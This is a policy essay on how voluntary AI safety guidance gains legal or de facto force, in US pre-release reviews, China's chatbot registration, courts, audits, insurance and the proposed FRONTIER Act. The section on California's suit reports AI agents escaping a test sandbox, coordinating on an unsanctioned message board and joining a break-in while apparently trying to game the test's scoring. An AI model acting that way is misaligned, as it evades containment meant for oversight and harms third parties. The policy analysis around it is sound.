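### OpenAI's limited preview

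On 25 June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. The next day around 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

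In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But the company accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were.

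### The unpublished framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later and announced a meeting with industry, but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

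In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication of the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

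### Whether the review is licensing in fact

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "'voluntary' in name only". He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, so his argument depends on the combined effect of several steps.

It starts from the government's ability to take a model off the market. The government showed with its June letter that it can do this within hours, whether or not a court would have upheld the letter.

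Conner then argues that other developers treat the letter as a threat to themselves, citing OpenAI's limited launch two weeks later. The timing alone proves little, and OpenAI said it agreed because it wanted a quick broad release. But that reason makes sense only if the company thought refusing could bring a longer delay.

Better evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that any developer that skips the voluntary review does so knowing that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Kessler has the power to issue export letters, and his answer publicly linked that power to the voluntary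 process.

Conner's next premise, that companies release their models when the government approves, relies on Axios' report of a green light. The White House denies the report, and the denial is legally correct because OpenAI needed no permit. But a company that changes its product and waits until officials are satisfied is acting much as it would if it needed one.

Finally, Conner argues that the government now makes the decisions a licensing authority would make, setting the standards and deciding who gets early access and when the public gets access, without explicit authority from Congress. The order supports the claim about standards, because the NSA sets the threshold for covered models. It only partly supports the claim about early access, because developers help choose the partners. The claim about timing depends on the GPT-5.6 case.

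Conner goes too far in describing the administration as "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, though this cooperation did not protect the company. There is no public evidence that it had refused a request, and it could not have refused to follow the framework, which did not exist yet.

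The contrary reading starts from the text of the order, which requires nothing of developers, so a company can ignore the framework without breaking any rule. The export letter relied on a 2018 statute that would have given the Commerce Department the same powers without the order. Kessler also insisted that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

This reading is correct about the sources of law, but it does not answer Conner's point about incentives. The two instruments have separate legal bases, but a developer deciding whether to share a model has to consider both. "De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. Whether it describes later releases depends on how officials use the framework, which is not public.

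Calling the US review "licensing" makes it sound more orderly than it is, because developers have none of the protections that applicants for a license normally have. Normally, a licensing authority publishes its criteria, must decide within a set time and gives reasons for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal the decision.

| Instrument | Kind of force | What a developer risks by ignoring it |
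|---|---|---|
| Export letter of 12 June | Legal | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | De facto | An export letter, or conflict with the government in some other form |
| Framework finished in August | Apparently only de facto | The same |
| CAISI's published guidance | Apparently none in this process | Nothing directly |

### The weak legal basis of the export letter

Even the letter's legal force is open to doubt. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could help military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

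It is also unclear whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

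For foreigners inside the US, the export rules apply only when technology is "released" to them. The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to release because it allows distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rules do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the US as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

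No court has settled whether the government's legal theory is right. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and the threat is effective even if the theory is wrong, because developers cannot be sure that a court would reject it.

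### What a secret text costs

A developer cannot plan around the threshold for a covered model without knowing what it is. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies may not know beforehand whether a model meets the classified criteria, and the public cannot comment on them. Suppose a start-up plans to launch a coding model on 1 March. If the model is covered, the start-up might need to offer it to the government by the end of January, before finishing its safeguards. If the model isn't covered, the start-up may lose customers to a competitor by waiting that month. It can ask for a determination, but the order sets no deadline for an answer.

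It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions, making the scores meaningless. But the government could still publish what the tests cover, how long a review takes and who qualifies as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The essay recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

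Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily check for favouritism. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee getting early access to a powerful model before an election while the Democratic National Committee does not. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened.

Secrecy also makes court challenges harder. OpenAI received a request, so there was no formal decision for it to challenge. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer whose review lasts 60 days instead of 30 could not sue on the basis of the order alone. The export statute exempts decisions under it from the usual law on court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. That is difficult without knowing the department's reasons.

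The Network's members publish their methods partly so that one institute can repeat another's tests, but Kenya or Singapore could not copy or use a classified American benchmark unless the US government chose to share it. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers could raise security concerns in their home countries by handing an unreleased model to an American spy agency.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner likewise wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

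### CAISI's role

CAISI's test results apparently inform the officials who can stop a release, although the executive order does not name CAISI. The order only requires the agencies in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its broad release, and tested Fable's old and new safeguards while the controls were in force. When members of Congress asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks.

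That does not make its published guidance binding. NIST's draft on automated benchmark evaluations would be relevant to measuring a model's hacking skills, but there is no public evidence that CAISI used it for GPT-5.6 or that the NSA's benchmarks follow it. The dispute over Fable was instead about how dangerous a particular way around a model's safeguards is.

Neither government nor industry had an agreed method for judging that. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards, on four criteria:

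- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. But a company should not write the test for its own case, so an institute could consult more widely and publish a similar scale. The Commerce Department could then commit to using it.

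Mayer Brown suggests a way to make such criteria public and binding. BIS could publish an export control that describes the technical features of the models it covers, and place the control in a temporary category for new technologies. If the control defined those features by reference to a published CAISI test, the test would gain legal force, and developers could run it themselves before launch to find out whether they needed a licence. BIS would still need a better answer to whether access is an export.

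### China's registration checklist

China's interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots for the general public. The measures exempt research and internal use, so a laboratory can train a model without registering it.

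The measures did not specify what a model had to score in the assessment. On 29 February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, set the required scores in a technical document called TC260-003. TC260's technical documents, like an AI institute's guidance, are not law, although TC260 is not an AI institute and companies help to draft its texts.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Others include discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The provider has to sample its training data and the model's answers and compare the results with fixed pass marks:

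| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

An official can check these numbers, but nobody could check the Network's "where possible". A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions to pass, so one that refuses 282 scores 94% and fails. The test is less precise than it looks because the sample is small. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% would fail more than 40% of the time by chance. The provider also writes its own questions and can test again.

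The document becomes compulsory in practice through the registration procedure:

1. The provider assesses its service against TC260-003, or hires somebody to do so, and writes a report.
2. It submits the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
3. Officials review the papers and test the model, often with questions of their own.
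4. If the national CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to the public register, and the provider can launch it.

A provider that has to wait for the Chinese regulator to accept its filing is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence, even though the procedure's name, *bei'an*, means filing for the record. Conner's argument about the US would be harder to dispute in China, because a published rule there makes the filing compulsory.

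Legal force is easier to distinguish from de facto force in China than in the US. The duty to undergo an assessment and register is legally binding. Under Article 21 of the interim measures, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws allow fines. Article 20 lets the CAC arrange for foreign services that break the rules to be blocked. The interim measures do not mention TC260-003, which came out half a year later. That document has de facto force because the regulator expects registration filings to include the assessment it describes.

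The document also tells providers that build on another company's foundation model to use a registered one. This gives small firms a reason to avoid unregistered models, which in turn gives developers a reason to register theirs.

By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These totals exclude apps that only call a registered model, which go through a lighter procedure with local authorities. The figures show that the CAC can process many applications, but not how many it turned down or how many companies gave up.

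On 25 April 2025 China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, while compulsory ones carry only "GB", so the text gained a higher formal rank without becoming compulsory in itself. The change made little difference to a company that wanted to launch a chatbot, since it still needed the regulator's acceptance.

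The checklist would be a poor guide to what a review should test. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it contains no test for any of these abilities. A model could pass every test in the table and still be highly capable of hacking. The American review has the opposite gap, since the order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities.

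### The two systems on the four questions

| | US review | China's registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the text | Nobody by law, but developers of highly capable models are under pressure | Nobody by law, but in practice providers that have to register |
| What happens otherwise | No penalty under the order, but a possible export letter | Probably no registration, and so no lawful public launch |
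| Whether later versions bind | Officials can change the criteria without telling the public | Through the regulator's practice, and the national standard came with six months' notice |
| How long the change took | 60 days to write the framework, though officials limited GPT-5.6 before it existed | Almost immediate for TC260-003, and 14 months to become a national standard |

Both governments moved faster than any legislature that had to turn guidance into detailed duties, because each could already stop a service. In China, companies can use the published pass marks to work out what to prepare, although officials can ask for more. In the US, a developer can learn the criteria only from the government, and Anthropic's case suggests that even weeks of joint testing may not reveal what officials will object to after launch.

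## Courts, insurers and auditors that treat guidance as the measure of care

Guidance can also gain force without being adopted by a legislature or agency, when a court uses it after an accident to decide whether a developer was careful. Insurers care about the court's decision because they pay the damages, and auditors need a written standard to check a company against. In accounting and electrical safety, those needs made voluntary standards nearly compulsory. This process has barely begun for AI, though a bill in Congress would speed up the part that depends on auditors.

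### Guidance as evidence of care

In an American negligence case, a lawyer who wants to use published guidance normally calls an expert to testify that the field regards it as reliable. The judge decides whether the guidance is relevant, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves.

Juries may hear about guidance that nobody was required to follow. Fryc cites two cases. In *Cook v. Royal Caribbean* (2012), a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care". *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000) concerned a child hurt on a school playground in South Carolina. The trial judge had excluded playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, because the school district had never adopted them. The appeals court ordered a new trial, and the state's Supreme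 Court agreed. An AI developer could not have the Network's best practice document excluded from such a court just because it had never adopted it.

"Not conclusive" also means that a company can lose even if it did what everyone else did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a gale sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Although only one tug company supplied its crews with radios, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". By this reasoning, a developer gains little from showing that its competitors also ignore the Network's document. Following the document would not guarantee success either, since a jury could decide that a careful developer would have done more.

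Even if the hospital in the hypothetical case showed that the developer ignored the advice on elicitation, it would still have to prove that the poor testing caused the harm. If the developer would have released the model with the same protections after a score of 60%, better testing would not have prevented the attack. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the hospital's claim would be stronger if the attack had injured patients.

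Juries judge a company by what it should have known when it acted, so a new edition of guidance can count as soon as it is published. Courts therefore get the main benefit of a dynamic reference (a law that automatically adopts each new edition) without giving the institute lawmaking power, because they can always find the new edition too strict or too lenient.

### Defective products and punitive damages

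Under strict product liability, an injured party has to show that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, but not that its maker was careless. According to Fryc, most states let juries consider industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective or its warning inadequate, but a minority do not. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), for instance, a Pennsylvania court excluded evidence that a scaffold met industry standards, because the issue was the scaffold's design, not its maker's care.

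Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but no trial followed. Fryc expects that following NIST or ISO standards could decide most strict liability cases about AI. That seems too strong, because these standards leave so much to the reader's judgement. A jury could accept that a company followed NIST's framework and still find that its model needed a clearer warning.

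Following a standard helps a defendant more when a court considers punitive damages, because it suggests good faith. But it does not protect a company that knew its product was dangerous. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), Tennessee's Supreme Court upheld punitive damages over a minivan seat that collapsed backwards in a crash and killed a baby. The company had followed industry standards, but it knew of the danger and had not warned buyers. A developer whose own tests reveal a dangerous ability would be in a similar position, even if those tests went beyond any guidance.

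Fryc writes that courts already use NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care, but cites no example. No American court appears to have relied on NIST's AI texts or an AI institute's guidance to decide whether a developer was careful. The older cases make it likely that a court eventually will, but they don't show how much weight it will give the guidance.

### California's suit against OpenAI

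A court may soon have to decide what careful testing requires. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, an incident SB 53 had not covered. The state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test that should have kept them isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

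Guidance could help the state prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger. In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a toolkit for isolating AI agents during tests. The toolkit considers separately which tools an agent can use, whether the agent can reach its host computer, and whether it can reach a network. After the toolkit's publication, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody expected agents to escape. But the state would also have to show what OpenAI failed to do and that doing it would have stopped the attack.

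The Network's document would be less useful to the state. Its advice to look out for loopholes is relevant, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. But OpenAI could fairly object that the document does not cover agents and came out in the same month as the attack.

OpenAI's published safety framework may matter more than any government document, because a company can hardly argue that its own promises are unreasonable. If the framework commits OpenAI to following an outside document, the state can cite that document as part of the promise. The case may also settle before a court rules on what careful containment involves.

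### When a company claims to follow guidance

A company can also make guidance enforceable against itself by advertising that it follows the guidance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive practices, including misleading claims that are likely to affect consumers' decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the guidance was binding or that anyone was harmed.

In 2016, the FTC relied on a NIST recommendation in a case against Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists. The company had advertised that its software protected patients' data with industry-standard encryption. The FTC alleged that the software used a weaker method than the one NIST recommended, and the company paid $250,000 to settle. The legal duty came from the advertisement, and the FTC used NIST's recommendation to check whether the encryption was "industry-standard".

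The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, had less success against the software company SolarWinds. It alleged, among other things, that the company had falsely claimed to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. In 2024 a judge let fraud claims over the company's security statement proceed, mainly because of what it promised about passwords and access controls. Those specific promises were thus easier to challenge than the general claim to follow a framework. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

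The FTC usually responds to a first deceptive claim with an order rather than a fine. The order can last 20 years, and each violation of it can cost more than $50,000.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of making a false claim about guidance, but it now has good reason to compare what developers say about their testing with what they do.

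### How auditors came to rely on COSO

Courts can work out what care required after the event, but auditors need a yardstick beforehand. Financial auditors found theirs in a voluntary text by COSO, a committee of five American accounting and finance associations. COSO published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992. Internal controls are the checks that keep a company's accounts reliable, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The framework describes five components of a good system:

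- the attitude of the people in charge
- the assessment of risks
- the checks themselves
- the flow of information
- monitoring of whether it all works

For ten years, no federal rule required companies to evaluate their controls against the COSO internal control framework. Then the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting work, and an outside auditor to give an opinion as well.

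The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not specify a standard for assessing a company's financial controls, but the SEC's rule of June 2003 requires managers to use a "suitable, recognized control framework" from a body that followed due process, including public comment. The SEC confirmed that COSO's framework qualified and mentioned a Canadian and a British text as possible alternatives. Most American companies chose COSO's, which their auditors already knew. A company that finds a serious weakness must disclose it, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

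Because the SEC's rule called for a "suitable" framework, it could also cover later editions without being amended. COSO revised its framework in 2013 and announced that the new edition would replace the old one after 15 December 2014. The SEC left its rule unchanged, but its staff warned that companies still using the 1992 text could expect questions about whether it remained suitable. Most companies switched to the new edition.

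A similar rule for AI would suit NIST's guidance better than the Network's, because NIST publishes drafts and invites anyone to comment, whereas governments negotiated the Network's document among themselves.

The SEC had predicted that checking would cost each company about $91,000 a year, but a 2005 survey of 217 companies found an average cost of about $4.4 million for the first year. Those companies were much larger than average, so the comparison overstates the SEC's error. Still, in 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from needing the auditor's opinion.

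A favorable report under the framework also proves less than the public may assume. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's controls over financial reporting two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023. The bank had kept accurate records of investments that were losing value as interest rates rose. An AI audit could fail in the same way if the auditor checked whether a developer had recorded its test results properly but not whether the model was safe to release.

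### How insurers spread the National Electrical Code

Fire insurers stood to lose money when factories began to install electric light, and they wrote rules for safe wiring after fires in New England textile mills around 1880. By 1895 the US had five competing sets of rules, so engineers, manufacturers and insurers met in New York in 1896 to agree on a single set. The fire underwriters published it in 1897 as the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, took over the code in 1911.

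Insurers could enforce the code before any law required it. They inspected the wiring, and an owner who refused to fix faults could pay more or lose coverage. Insurers also supported a laboratory that William Merrill had opened in 1894 to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose "UL" label still appears on plugs and lamps.

Cities and states later wrote the code into law, so failing an inspection became a legal problem as well as an insurance problem. The association issues a new edition every three years, but states and cities usually adopt a specific edition, often with their own changes, so some are several years behind the latest one.

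The code had advantages that AI guidance lacks. Fires were common, investigators could often trace one to bad wiring, and a fire in one mill did not spread to all the others. So an insurer that covered thousands of buildings could learn which rules reduced its losses.

### What insurers are doing about AI

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. An insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to ask whether a customer follows guidance on it.

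Other companies sell insurance specifically for AI, and some link it to a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for the AI agents that businesses use. An agent that passes tests against AIUC-1 can qualify for insurance. The standard draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so NIST's guidance reaches these customers indirectly.

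No insurance policy on the market appears to refer to an AI institute's guidance. But insurers rarely publish the questionnaires they use to assess applicants, so guidance may already affect some premiums without outsiders knowing. If so, the customers affected are mostly companies that use AI, and they might ask developers for evidence of proper testing, as factory owners once asked suppliers for approved equipment.

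Insurers have too little data to price the largest risks of frontier models. Suppose an insurer has observed five developers for four years each, and none has caused a loss of $1 billion. At the usual 95% confidence level, those 20 developer-years are consistent with a yearly risk anywhere between zero and about 14%. The expected annual cost of insuring a $1 billion loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $140 million. The insurer also can't tell whether developers that follow the Network's document cause fewer losses, so it has no basis for offering them a discount.

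More data would not solve the problem of losses that happen together. Thousands of customers may rely on the same model, and one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is less than a third of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is $1 billion in property damage. When Congress faced a comparable gap with nuclear power in 1957, it limited operators' liability and promised public money above the insured amount, but it has created nothing similar for AI.

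Frontier developers also seem to have no general duty to buy insurance. The largest have billions of dollars and can pay for many losses themselves, so they can refuse an insurer's conditions and go without coverage, unlike a mill owner who had to satisfy an insurer to get a loan.

### The FRONTIER Act

Sarbanes-Oxley created demand for audits against a framework, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do the same for AI safety. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 23 July and describes it as part of the wider Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June.

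The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives larger developers more duties. Revenue and spending on AI count over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo an annual audit |
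| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organisation |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a dangerous model with fewer operations and have no duties under the bill.

The bill would require a large developer's framework to explain how the company incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Unlike California's SB 53, it does not require best practices to have industry consensus, so a government's best practices could qualify. But the bill does not define "widely-accepted". The ten members of the Network accepted its July document, yet a company could argue that evaluators and developers have not. The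 practices must also be "for risk mitigation", which may exclude the document because it is about measurement.

The Under Secretary could settle these doubts. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, after public comment, and then review them every year. The requirements could name particular guidance that every framework must address. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says frameworks must conform to these requirements, but the bill's section on frameworks does not expressly require this. Its drafters would be wise to add that duty.

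An outside auditor would check every year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted" auditing practices, which AI auditors have only just begun to develop, so guidance from CAISI or the Network would be an obvious source. The audit would not test whether the framework was any good, so a company with vague promises would pass easily.

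### Licensed verifiers and corrective action

For the very largest developers, the bill would also require a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself and the company's handling of risk are adequate. Risk would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. No institute has published a method for comparing the two.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it will keep them current. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and would revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. An applicant could strengthen its plan by using published government guidance, but the bill does not require this.

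The procedure for corrective action shows how much the verifier could demand. Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer tested hacking ability with the safeguards on, and recommends a new test with them off:

1. By 15 March the developer has to tell the verifier in writing what it will do. It answers that it will change the test for its next model but not repeat this one.
2. Within seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion. It finds the answer inadequate.
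3. By 31 March the developer has to send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion.

The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing a step, but the bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules would have to define when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until then, the pressure would come mainly from having to publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

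Guidance would have its clearest legal effect on the verifiers. The bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. As a matter of law, a verifier has not committed wilful misconduct if it met its duties and followed the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations". A non-binding recommendation could therefore decide whether a verifier wins in court, which would give verifiers a strong reason to follow it closely.

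The department would also have to apply any relevant methods it has published, and attach the results, before the Secretary could make the formal finding needed for a final suspension. Anthropic got no such assessment with the June export letter. The Secretary could still impose a provisional order of up to 45 days without first doing this assessment.

Under the June draft, CAISI would have both written voluntary guidelines and licensed the verifiers, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. CAISI could then have favoured applicants that used its guidelines. The July bill gives licensing to the Under Secretary and does not mention CAISI.

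### The bill's prospects

The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed in August for a September committee session and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

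On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text does not appear to be out yet, so the revision could still change the phrase "widely-accepted" or make corrective action compulsory.

Some critics want more than audits. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group complained the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the July bill's limits on state law and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. The Pentagon's cybersecurity cases showed that whistleblowers matter for an audit system. Like the June draft, the July bill would leave ordinary negligence law in place.

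One rival proposal, a House Democrat's draft bill, would make it easier to sue AI developers, and more lawsuits would give courts more chances to use guidance as evidence. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes both proposals. A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

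| Route | Who must follow the text | Consequence of ignoring it | Later versions | Time from guidance to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Nobody, but a court may ask any developer about it | Damages, if carelessness caused the harm | Count as evidence once published | Apparently no AI ruling yet |
| Public claim | Companies that claim to follow it | An FTC order, then fines for breaking the order | Depends on the wording of the claim | As soon as a company makes the claim |
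| COSO | In practice, most listed American companies | Doubts about the company's report, and possible SEC action | Took over after a transition, without a new rule | 11 years |
| National Electrical Code | Anyone who installs wiring where the law adopts it | A failed inspection, and perhaps loss of insurance | States and cities adopt new editions | Varied by place, with insurers acting first |
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, if the rules name the text | Up to $1 million a day | Through yearly reviews of the rules | At least several months after enactment |

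### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a public board to inspect auditors, but companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

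The FRONTIER Act would likewise bar a large developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar audit fees that depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether they are independent. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one when the contract ends.

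An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked strongly affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

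Copying the whole arrangement would probably require a change to the bill, which lets each developer hire its own auditor and verifier. It would also be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, and many already work with the same companies. The repeated measurements would be easier to introduce, because the Under Secretary could already order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This would work only if the first verifier had recorded the prompts, settings and scores, as the Network's document advises.

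## Nuclear safety standards: what conventions did and did not make binding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, has published safety standards since 1958. Writers on AI often cite the agency as proof that governments can agree on common rules for a dangerous technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, lists the Convention on Nuclear Safety among the mechanisms of a system it calls "both coercive and cooperative". According to a common account, the IAEA's standards were advisory until later conventions made them binding.

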